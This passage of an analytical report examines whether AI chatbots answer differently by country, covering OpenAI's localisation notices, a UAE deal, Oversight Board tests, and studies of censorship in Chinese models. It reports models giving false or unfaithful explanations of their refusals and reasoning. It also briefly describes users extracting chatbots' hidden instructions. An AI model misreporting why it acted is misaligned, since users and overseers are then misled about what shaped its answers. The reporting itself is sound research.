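OpenAI has updated the Spec at least twice since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the update of 18 December 2025 as mainly about teenage users. The update of 18 August 2026 added more on teenagers, clarified how models should handle false premises, and included a new section on being clear about what they can do. Neither summary mentions localisation or local law, so the exception has probably survived. However, both updates included smaller edits that the summaries do not list, and one of these could have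 changed the exception, which is only seven words long.

OpenAI's promises about notices and localisation cover products that it provides directly to consumers. In the Spec, OpenAI only encourages developers who build on its API and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its consumer principles. The promises therefore probably don't cover ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI is adapting to the Estonian curriculum, although OpenAI describes that pilot in the same statement as the promises.

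OpenAI says anyone can get a "transparent experience" from its consumer products. A student in Estonia could compare an answer from a school's chatbot with one from ordinary ChatGPT, but this doesn't help people in countries where ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI can also insert system messages that developers cannot see, so a bank that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API might not know about an instruction that affects the bank's customers.

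### ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its February statement, the news site Semafor reported that the company was planning two versions of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). One was the global ChatGPT, which would remain available to the public. OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when a restriction applied.

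The other is a fine-tuned version that OpenAI was developing for the country's government with G42, an AI conglomerate based in Abu Dhabi. The partners expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and it might also restrict some content.

One unnamed person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This single source described what the customer wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to build. OpenAI has reasons to keep this customer happy. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and OpenAI was seeking another $50 billion when the article appeared.

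OpenAI's promises to consumers would not necessarily cover a version of ChatGPT made for the government. Its ban on manipulation would apply, but whether following a political line amounts to manipulation depends on who uses the chatbot and for what. A civil servant might reasonably want a tool that drafts speeches in line with government policy, as a press office does. But if the same tool answered citizens' questions about an imprisoned activist, the political line could mislead those who thought they were using ordinary ChatGPT.

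#### What has happened since

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of them covers a system that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules. A pilot for food imports is already running on computers in the UAE. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) quotes a senior official saying the partnership began early in the year, which is about when Semafor published its report.

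This system is very different from a chatbot with a political outlook, so it neither confirms nor refutes what Semafor's source said. But it lets officials trace each assessment back to the rule behind it, which would also be useful in ChatGPT. A good notice within an answer would let a user trace an omission to the rule that caused it.

OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to bring its models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE. This could matter more for disclosure, because OpenAI's promise of notices may not apply to pupils who use the models through a school's subscription or an Inception42 product. The school or Inception42 would then have to decide whether to provide notices.

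#### What a notice might look like

OpenAI's statement and Semafor's article both describe the notices as planned, and neither reproduces an actual notice. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates the law.

OpenAI promised in its February statement that ChatGPT would answer as much of a question as it could, then identify the kind of information it had left out and explain why. The message in Semafor's example would be worse, because it rejects the whole question and tells users that they may have broken the law by asking it. A ban on promoting something doesn't necessarily make it illegal to ask about it, and a frightened user may not ask again. It would be more accurate to tell users that the law restricts what the company can provide.

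### What other developers publish

In its July 2026 study, the Oversight Board cites public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI. All six tell users not to break local laws. This rule governs what users may do but doesn't cover whether the company will change an answer because of those laws, so it discloses less than even a general clause would.

The Board also refers to some more specific statements on related subjects, such as political neutrality and requests to remove posts, but users can't learn from them which answers change in which country.

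| Company | What the Board cites | How it bears on country-specific answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The original version of its "constitution" for its chatbot, Claude, refers to human rights, and the company says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed | Gives users a standard to hold Claude to, in any country |
| Google | Its AI principles refer to human rights, and it publishes data on government requests to remove content | Offers a standard and some experience of reporting government requests |
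| Meta | It publishes data on restricted content, and tells users when it removes a post because of a government request | Shows that a large company can give individual notices |
| xAI | It aims to "maximize" users' control, and its sister service X reports on government requests | Suggests a preference for few restrictions, but not what happens when a law requires one |
| DeepSeek | Its terms tell users not to break local laws | Covers users' conduct only |

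The reports on government requests are the most promising template for disclosure, but companies developed them for posts, videos and search results. Companies can count requests to remove a link because the official has to identify the link. A request to make a chatbot more respectful towards the president may not mention any particular answer. The company might respond by retraining the model, which could change thousands of answers without removing any item the report would count.

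The Board concluded that it is unclear how AI companies handle local laws that conflict with international human rights standards. Users who are refused therefore have little to go on except the chatbot's own explanation, which can be false. In the Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a protest flyer about Turkey's president, citing a rule that applied to any political figure "regardless of country", but it made flyers against leaders of other countries. A reliable notice has to come from whatever applies the restriction, not from the model's own account of why it refused.

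### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to give users a "clear and specific notice" whenever legal restrictions influence an answer or cause a refusal. The notice should name the jurisdiction and the restriction. In its report's executive summary, the Board extends this to answers influenced by company policy, formal government requests and informal government pressure, but the version at the end of the report mentions only legal restrictions.

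The longer list matters because governments don't always rely on a law. An official can ask a company to remove something under the company's own rules, and the company can report the removal as ordinary moderation. The Board had already seen this problem at Meta and recommended that the company publish separate figures for government requests that cite its own rules and those that cite national law. An AI company could likewise disguise a government request by adopting it as a safety policy.

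OpenAI promises to notify users of omissions only when the law requires them. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers because an official had complained, and no law required the change, the promise would not apply. The change could still violate the Spec's rule on objectivity, but users would have to discover it themselves.

The Board also recommends that companies disclose and explain how they respond to government requests at every stage of a model's life, from training, fine-tuning and pre-release reviews to the answers the model is already giving. Companies should publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, so that people can judge a decision against a rule the company set in advance. For the UAE, this would mean publishing what the government asked for and what OpenAI agreed to, including for a version the public never uses.

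Companies should also explain their approach to the businesses and governments that build on their models. The Board suggests doing this in the documents that developers already publish when they release a model, often called system cards or model cards. A bank that builds on a model, for example, could then learn about a restriction before its customers encounter it.

There is some evidence that individual notices are practical. After a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta began telling users in 2024 why it had removed their content, including when a government had requested the removal, and it published evidence that the notices were reaching people. But Meta was telling people about recorded decisions to remove specific posts they had written, whereas a chatbot company would have to tell users about missing text that its chatbot may never have generated.

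Restrictions are easier to disclose when a filter applies them than when they come from training. A service can detect that its filter has blocked an answer and show a message. When training has made a model more cautious about a government, there may be no step at which anything is removed, and the model cannot reliably detect that its answer would have been different. The Board recommends looking for restrictions that models pick up by accident, reporting them and correcting them. For a deliberately fine-tuned version, such as the one for the UAE government, a permanent label on the product and a public description of the changes would be more dependable than relying on the model to add a notice.

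### Objections to notices

A notice can reveal some of what the company is trying to withhold. Suppose a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from repeating a false claim that a private citizen was arrested for fraud. If the company followed OpenAI's formula by specifying the type of information removed, it might tell users that it had left out a criminal allegation, which could damage the person's reputation almost as much as the original claim. The company could instead show the same general notice in every answer about a private person, but then, as with Yahoo China, users would learn nothing from it about the answer they were reading.

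This objection is much weaker for political restrictions. People in Thailand already know they can go to prison for insulting the king, and international human rights law requires limits on speech to be clear enough for people to follow. A notice that names the law therefore doesn't reveal anything that anyone has a right to keep secret.

Detailed notices could help people get around a restriction by rewording a request until the notice disappears. When someone requests sexual images of a real person, the company has a good reason to name the law but not the words or features that triggered the filter. Most users don't need those details.

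A government might ban companies from telling users that an answer leaves something out for legal reasons. OpenAI has promised to indicate such omissions in each response, with no exception for such bans, so one would create another conflict between its commitments and the law. OpenAI could refuse the whole question without giving a reason, which would at least avoid presenting an incomplete answer as complete. It could also publish its list of restrictions from another country. Users in London would then know that the service was different in Bangkok, and some people in Bangkok would hear about it from abroad.

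A company may have a commercial reason not to show notices even where it is free to choose, as in China. Albergotti points out that censoring answers brings bad press, and that people in strict countries could turn to open models that run on their own devices without the restrictions. Each notice gives those people a reason to switch.

A notice can be useful even though many people will probably ignore it, as they do cookie banners. A journalist can photograph it, a lawyer can challenge the company's reading of the law, and a researcher can count how often it appears. Users are also more likely to read a short notice where the missing text would have been than a line at the bottom of every answer.

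If a company applies notices inconsistently, they may do more harm to the users who read them. Someone who has seen ChatGPT label several omissions might reasonably assume that an unlabelled answer is complete. If the service labels only what its filters remove, while the model's training softens other answers, the labels have encouraged a false assumption. To avoid this, the company would have to state which kinds of restriction its notices cover and test whether similar answers differ between countries when no notice appears.

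## What measurements show

Few researchers have run a controlled test of whether chatbots answer differently by country. Such a test would send the same question in the same language many times from each of two countries, and change nothing else. More often, studies change the language of the question or the country it is about, so this evidence is easier to weigh one variable at a time.

### User location

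Lipphardt and colleagues ran the largest study of user location, which simulated access from twelve countries. They collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. Location could affect only the eight models reached through the companies' APIs. The researchers ran the other seven, and a second copy of DeepSeek V3, on their own servers.

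The researchers gathered the statements from news outlets, reports and people from each country, then sorted them into politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and a miscellaneous group of dangerous or cruel requests. For each country and category, they picked ten statements by hand and up to ten more at random. They sent the hand-picked statements to every model from every available location.

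Three language models then voted on whether each reply was an outright refusal. For soft moderation, two language models voted alongside a classifier that the team trained on about 31,000 examples. The classifier flagged 54% of replies, while the language models flagged 16% and 17%. Two people checked more than 12,000 classifications and found the classifier accurate in 91% of cases.

The classifier's training is a weakness. Many of the "moderated" examples were replies to 102 offensive prompts, and many of the "unmoderated" ones were replies to 102 harmless prompts, such as a remark about sunny weather. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise sensitive subjects. The vote reduces this problem. The problem also affects comparisons between locations less than the overall rates, because the same software judged every reply.

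The table gives the share of replies that the study counted as moderated, hard or soft.

| What varied | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Type of statement | 13% (religion) | 70% (miscellaneous) |
| Model | 21% (GPT-4.1) | 38% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Language | 22% (Portuguese) | 34% (Zulu) |
| Location | 30% (average of all locations) | 33% (Russia) |

Location seems to matter least. In their conference slides for the paper, Lipphardt and colleagues said that location had a small impact, language had a large one, and the content and the choice of model had the largest. The paper calls the impact of location significant, but with this many replies even a small difference can easily be statistically significant.

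#### Testing the headline claims

Even Russia's three extra percentage points may not reflect any difference in how a model treats Russian users. Only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 were available there. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most restrictive model in the study, and GPT-4.1, the least restrictive, was unavailable. Leaving out lenient models raises a country's average even if each model gives the same replies everywhere. Russia's rate was significantly higher than that of every other country except Cuba and Iran, where only DeepSeek was available. The researchers suggest regulation, culture or infrastructure as possible causes, but they describe no adjustment for the missing models.

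According to the abstract, moderation rates differ by up to 60% between locations. This is a relative difference, so a rise from 10% to 16% would count as 60%. The abstract's example compares two languages, German and Zulu, rather than two locations.

The study's best evidence is the Gemini 2.5 Flash result, because a comparison within one model avoids the problem of missing models. Gemini moderated statements about German politics far more often from India than from Brazil, with Germany in between. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between India and Brazil less than once in 10,000 times.

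That figure probably overstates how certain the result is. Each country's replies came from only about 20 statements, each in about a dozen languages. If a few statements in the random part of the Indian batch were more sensitive, they would have raised the rate in every language at once. The researchers also did not repeat the tests, so they could not measure how much Gemini's replies vary under identical conditions.

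The direction of the gap is also hard to explain as a company rule. Moderation from Brazil was 34% above average across all models and all countries' politics, but for Gemini on German politics, Brazil had the lowest of these three rates.

#### Newer tests

The models in that study date from early 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations. In *Location, Location, Generation*, the most careful recent test of location, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied which websites ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In October 2026 they sent 300 commercial questions through the companies' APIs with web search available. Some asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), some had answers that depend on the place, such as the sales tax on a car, and some were not local ("best robot vacuum").

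The researchers sent every question twice from each setting to measure the ordinary variation between answers. They defined the overlap between two answers as the number of websites cited in both, divided by the number cited in at least one. Their index is the average overlap between repeats from the same setting minus the average overlap between answers from different settings. If the overlap averages 0.5 between repeats and 0.1 between answers from two countries, the index is 0.4. An index of zero means that location made no difference beyond chance.

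| Comparison between countries | Nearby | Depends on place | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, changing the network location | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ChatGPT, changing the location the app declares | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Gemini, changing the network location | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's answers did not vary with where the connection came from, but they did vary with a location passed to it by the application, down to the city. Gemini's answers varied with the country of the network but not with declared coordinates, and they were alike for New York and Los Angeles. Tests over the same Canadian connection three days apart gave an index of 0.05 or less, so the passage of time does not explain the differences in Gemini's answers.

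Chen and Koudas did not ask about politics, and they used small models, so their results do not show that either company restricts anything by country. But the results affect how other studies should be interpreted. A researcher who tests OpenAI's API through a VPN may find no difference because the API's answers do not depend on the network. With Gemini, a difference may appear because the model retrieved different web pages, even if no one wrote a rule about the subject. This might not explain the earlier Gemini result, since Lipphardt and colleagues do not mention turning on web search.

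*Poli-Bias* (2026) compared seven models' answers about international conflicts with and without a line stating the user's nationality. On average, the line moved answers only slightly towards the user's country, and the shift was statistically significant for just one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Even for that model, the answer moved towards the user's country in 21% of pairs and away from it in 9%. The line changed the answers considerably, but mostly in no particular direction. Someone who compared single answers given to an "Indian" and a "German" user would therefore almost always find a difference and could easily invent a reason for it.

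Some reports about location do not separate its effect from that of language. According to Ynetnews' *Ask ChatGPT about Israel*, the Israeli company Whitebox found that ChatGPT framed Israel differently for users in Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. The report attributes this to location and language together, so location alone may have had no effect. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) describes automated tests covering five European countries before the 2024 European elections. The search engine queries came from those countries, but the researchers simulated location for the chatbots by writing in the local language.

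### Subject country

The Oversight Board ran the best-known test of whether models answer differently depending on the country they are asked about. That test produced the flyers about King Charles and the King of Thailand. In March 2026 the Board sent requests about ten jurisdictions from Australia to ten models from six companies. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

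In each jurisdiction the Board chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It made seven requests about each one:

- a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it and whether the user should support it
- an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing it

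The Board obtained 13,524 replies. Its automatic classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

For the flyers and ordinary limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% about restrictive ones. Refusal rates for the two groups were about the same for opinions (41% for both) and violence (94% and 92%). The gap therefore appeared when a user wanted help criticising a restrictive country's rulers, not in every question about such a country. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks.

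The average hides large differences between models. The table gives the refusal rates that the Oversight Board reports for flyers and ordinary limericks.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
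| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some of these figures are less reliable than the overall result. For example, the Board says Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but a separate table in its report lists a 25% refusal rate for that model for Taiwan.

If the figures are right, Google sells one model with a wide gap and another with none, so a company-wide policy of applying foreign speech laws is unlikely. Other results count against the idea that models have simply learned which countries ban criticism. Turkey enforces its law on insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced all five flyers against President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive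 jurisdictions.

A model may instead have learned to avoid subjects that people write about as dangerous or disputed. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk if the government was restrictive, compared with 12% if it was permissive. That caution might help a student in Riyadh but not someone planning a legal protest in Brisbane. The Oversight Board doesn't claim to know the cause, but it suggests that some of the weaker patterns come from training data and that the more consistent ones probably come from the later stages of training, when a company shapes how the model behaves.

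DeepSeek-V3 gave 60 yes-or-no opinions about China's authorities, and all were favourable. DeepSeek-R1's opinions about China's authorities were favourable 84% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4 Fast. Only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's opinions about Turkey's authorities were favourable, so it did not treat all restrictive governments alike.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this home-country effect more directly. They set the same requests in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution cannot explain the difference, because it would apply equally to every setting.

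The Chinese models' refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government. They refused requests to mobilise people more often even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly removed posts that could lead to collective action more consistently than they removed criticism. Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the pattern, since Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design.

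*InfoOps Bench* (2026) offers more direct evidence of a deliberate restriction. It gave 19 models 50 claims that were critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models complied almost as often as they did with other political content, with drops of less than 10 percentage points. Kimi K3's compliance rate fell by 64 points. For 55 of 200 prompts, its maker, Moonshot, returned a content-filter error, so those refusals came from a filter rather than the model. A model may pick up a habit from its training data by accident, but someone has to decide what a filter blocks.

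### Prompt language

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, a June 2026 audit, tested how chatbots answer questions about rules and public services when the user does not name a country. It gave seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, 60 short prompts in English and Mandarin, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". It used three sets of instructions with each prompt, which produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each answer, recorded which country's rules the answer assumed. A second person independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

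When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and mainland China's rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. Without added instructions, they more often compared several countries or gave general answers. Even then, the American models used Chinese rules in 43% of their answers in Chinese and in fewer than 1% of their answers in English.

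All seven models leaned toward the rules of the country associated with the prompt's language, and the developer's own country had surprisingly little effect. When they had to give one answer, the Chinese models used American rules for English prompts more often than the American models did (81% against 70%), and the American models used China's rules for Chinese prompts more often than the Chinese models did (59% against 46%). English text about taxes and pensions may be mostly about the United States, and Chinese text mostly about China. That is probably a better explanation than bias toward the developer's country or compliance with its law. The audit cannot rule out other causes, including small differences in translation and hidden instructions from the companies.

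This behaviour can cause trouble even if no one intends it. A Mandarin speaker who has lost a job in Germany could get a fluent explanation of Chinese unemployment insurance and miss a German deadline. In this case, an answer based on the user's location would be more useful than one based on their language. The audit recommends that a service ask where the user is or say which country's rules it is describing.

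Language also affects political answers. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave the same models the same statements about the war in Ukraine in different languages, then matched the answers to countries by official language. Answers leaned further towards Russia in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably and the government gives Ukraine less aid. The study compared languages, so it does not show whether answers also vary with the user's country.

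Chupilkin proposes that models absorb rival accounts of the war from text in different languages. There is separate evidence that models encounter state media in training. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to such material can make a model describe the institutions and leaders promoted in the material more favourably. An American company's model could therefore have a pro-government slant in Chinese even if the company had no contact with Chinese officials.

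A model's answers about Taiwan's sovereignty can change when only the script of the question changes. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) cites work by Ko in which 15 of 17 models answered such questions differently in Chinese and English. It also reports a benchmark in which Kimi K3 passed all ten opening questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified characters. Ten questions is a small test, but the gap is very large, and poor translation is unlikely to explain it because only the characters changed. The model may have learned mainland positions along with the script, since most text in Simplified characters comes from mainland China. Or a filter may list phrases in Simplified characters and miss the same phrases in Traditional characters.

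The Zulu result in the twelve-country study is much harder to interpret. Lipphardt and colleagues translated their statements into German with DeepL and into Zulu with Google Translate, because DeepL did not support Zulu. Native speakers checked the translations and made only minor edits. The higher rate for Zulu could still come from slightly unnatural wording, from models trained on little Zulu, or from classifiers that are less accurate on Zulu replies. The study did not include harmless statements, which would have shown whether models also give vaguer answers in Zulu when there is nothing to moderate.

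### Spillover from China

#### Chatbots and APIs

For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders examined what Chinese chatbots tell people outside China. Its staff set up accounts with New York as the location and Simplified Chinese as the language, then gave DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics.

None of the three chatbots gave any information about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as soon as it reached "Liu". They also asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison. Both times it gave nearly the same answer about China's independent judiciary, without naming her. Qwen dismissed reports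 of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation".

China's Interim Measures do not require this for a user in New York. The result agrees with tests by Ablove and colleagues in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Like them, Reporters Without Borders did not compare its results with what users in mainland China see. It also reports examples rather than counts, so it is hard to say how common each kind of answer was.

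Reporters Without Borders, which tested three consumer chatbots, says that switching to English, French or Japanese made almost no difference to their answers. Other tests found larger differences between languages. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Both findings could be correct, because Kimi was not one of the three chatbots, and consumer chatbots have filters around the model.

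The restrictions can also affect businesses with no interest in Chinese politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports a test of how well models answer questions about companies' annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare (18 in 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers), but no other model refused any question.

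Kimi K2.6 refused a further 20 questions when the researchers used Moonshot's own API, but answered all 20 when they sent identical requests through another company's service. A restriction inside the model should have affected both services, so the most likely cause is a filter on Moonshot's API.

Response speed is weaker evidence of a filter. In the twelve-country study, moderated replies took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 6.0 seconds for unmoderated ones. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that services may stop some requests early. But the moderated replies were also less than half as long, and shorter replies take less time to generate.

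#### Downloaded weights

Some restrictions stay with a model after someone downloads it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied such restrictions in DeepSeek's R1. They identified sensitive subjects from 1,965 articles that had been removed from the Chinese internet, then collected questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more.

Many models from any country refuse questions about violence or hacking. To exclude those, the researchers dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. One of OpenAI's models also refused about 83% of an existing collection of questions about Chinese political topics, so counting R1's refusals on that collection would have greatly exaggerated the effect of Chinese restrictions. The researchers then kept only the questions that R1 would not answer properly, which left about 10,030.

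In 97.3% of these cases R1 gave a stock positive statement about China, for instance that Taiwan has been part of the country "since ancient times", and in the other 2.7% it explicitly refused. In both kinds of answer it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces first, which suggests that it learned a separate response to these subjects in training. The researchers selected questions that triggered this behaviour, so their figures describe the form it takes, not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

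The twelve-country study suggests that part of the restriction is in the models' weights, and the hosted service seems to add more. On statements about China, the Chinese models that Lipphardt and colleagues ran on their own servers moderated 36% of the time, compared with 22% for the other local models. On statements about religion in China, DeepSeek V3 moderated about 24% of the time when run locally and 41% through the company's API.

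It is less clear what happens when another developer builds on these weights. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But according to *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. Both accounts can be true if the outcome depends on how a developer retrains the model. Either way, a user in Stockholm may not know that the chatbot on a local company's website is built on a Chinese model.

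### Deliberate geofences and other explanations

If a service deliberately geofences its answers, they should change whenever the location signal changes and stay the same when only the date or the wording changes. If the service also explains why the answer changed, that is further evidence of a deliberate geofence. Among these measurements, only the refusals to serve whole countries fit this pattern well.

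| Finding | Likeliest explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' APIs refuse to serve some countries | Deliberate geofence | The service tells the user that it does not cover the country |
| ChatGPT and Gemini cite different sources by place | Localisation of web searches | The effect is larger than the variation between repeats and extends to ordinary shopping questions |
| Gemini moderates German politics more from India | Unknown, possibly chance | Nobody repeated the questions, and no obvious law fits the order of the countries |
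| Russia has the highest moderation rate | Missing models | Only three of the eight online models worked there |
| Moonshot's API blocks criticism of China | Deliberate filter, with no sign of a geofence | The API returns a filter error |
| DeepSeek's downloaded R1 gives stock answers on China | Training, probably deliberate | The behaviour is specific to China and survives without DeepSeek's servers |
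| Models refuse more criticism of repressive governments | Training, perhaps unintended | Rates vary widely between models and do not follow the laws closely |
| Models assume a country from the prompt's language | Training data | American and Chinese models make the same assumption |
| Models moderate Zulu more than German | Little training data, translation or classifier error | The study cannot separate these causes |

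None of these studies found a chatbot that answered a political question in one country but reliably withheld the answer in another. This is limited reassurance, because most of the location tests used APIs and changed only the network address. They could have missed rules like WeChat's or Apple's, which depend on other signals. OpenAI's planned notices would appear in ChatGPT itself, so API tests would miss them.

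## Whether users can tell which version they receive

Suppose the person in Bangkok asks a chatbot for a leaflet criticising the king and gets a refusal. She wants to know whether someone in London would have got the leaflet. The refusal could read the same whether it came from a rule about Thailand, a rule for every country, caution the model learned in training or a faulty filter. To find out more, she has to ask again under different conditions, and the right conditions depend on how the service decides where she is.

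### One user and one answer

Many refusals give no reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, GPT-4o mostly gave bare refusals (92%), as did two of Meta's Llama models (77% and 68%), though newer models gave reasons more often than these older ones. A short answer is also a weak clue to which version a user has received. When Lipphardt and colleagues compared websites with APIs, ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on its website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the website. Length can therefore depend on product settings unrelated to the topic.

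A user could ask the chatbot why it refused, but its explanation may be a guess. In late 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text and showed an error message, according to the AI Incident Database. NDTV quoted ChatGPT's explanation that the name resembled a flagged entity and that the safeguards maintained compliance with "legal and ethical considerations". A user in Germany who read this might have blamed German law, but OpenAI then said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. After the fix, ChatGPT replied that it wasn't sure what had happened, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024). The tool was probably separate from the model, which would have left the model with no record of the block.

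Models also fail to mention influences in the text they are given. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment that rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the pattern.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 downloadable models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer that the user supposedly favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found such acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read.

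*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that this is evidence of false explanations, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be right, but the user in Bangkok still needs to know about the influence that the explanation leaves out.

Self-critical explanations are no more reliable than confident ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models estimated an author's age, then explained their mistakes after being given the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but in the blind sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence.

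A user can sometimes get the model to reveal its instructions. Fortune (2023) reported that a student, David An, had extracted the instructions for Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. They included the user's city and a rule against mentioning the location unless it was relevant. Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to repeat its instructions for web searches, and found that it could use his location, presumably from his IP address, without asking him. A model can invent such text, so the text is more credible if several new chats produce the same wording. Even genuine instructions would not show whether the service also uses a separate filter.

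### Matching the test to the location signal

To reveal a rule, a test has to change the signal that the rule uses.

| Signal | Test that could reveal the rule | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Connect through a VPN exit in each country | The service may treat VPN connections differently, so both sides need one |
| Account region | Open a new account in each region | An old account has history and memory that a new one lacks |
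| Billing address | Pay for new accounts with a card from each country | The paid plans may include different features |
| Phone number or SIM card | Register with a number from each country, or swap the SIM | A new SIM can also change the IP address |
| Device model | Use a phone made for each market | The phones may run different software versions |
| GPS | Allow location access in one session and refuse it in another | Refusing access may make the service fall back on the IP address |

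A VPN changes only the first of these. If the service uses her account region, the Bangkok user will get the same refusal through a London VPN, and she may wrongly conclude that people in London get it too. The same will happen if the rule depends on where she bought her phone.

Some rules depend on two signals at once. A phone bought in Paris reportedly gets Apple's Chinese AI features only if its owner is in mainland China and has a mainland billing address, so changing only one of these would make no difference. To account for such rules, a tester can start with all Thai signals and replace them one at a time with British ones, then do the reverse. Testing every combination is also manageable, since three signals with two possible values each make eight combinations.

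The tests can be risky because some governments, including China's, restrict VPNs, and a company may close the user's account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes OpenAI's warning that using its API from an unsupported country can lead to suspension. In Thailand, the leaflet itself may be the bigger danger, since insulting the king is illegal even with a VPN.

She could more safely have a friend in London ask the chatbot about the leaflet, then compare the answer with one she already has. A consistent difference would suggest that they receive different versions, but it would not show which signal mattered, because the friend's network, account and phone all differ from hers. One answer from each is not enough, because a chatbot can give the same person different answers to the same question.

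### Designing a sound audit

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots' websites with their APIs. It does not study location, but most of its precautions would also suit a comparison between countries.

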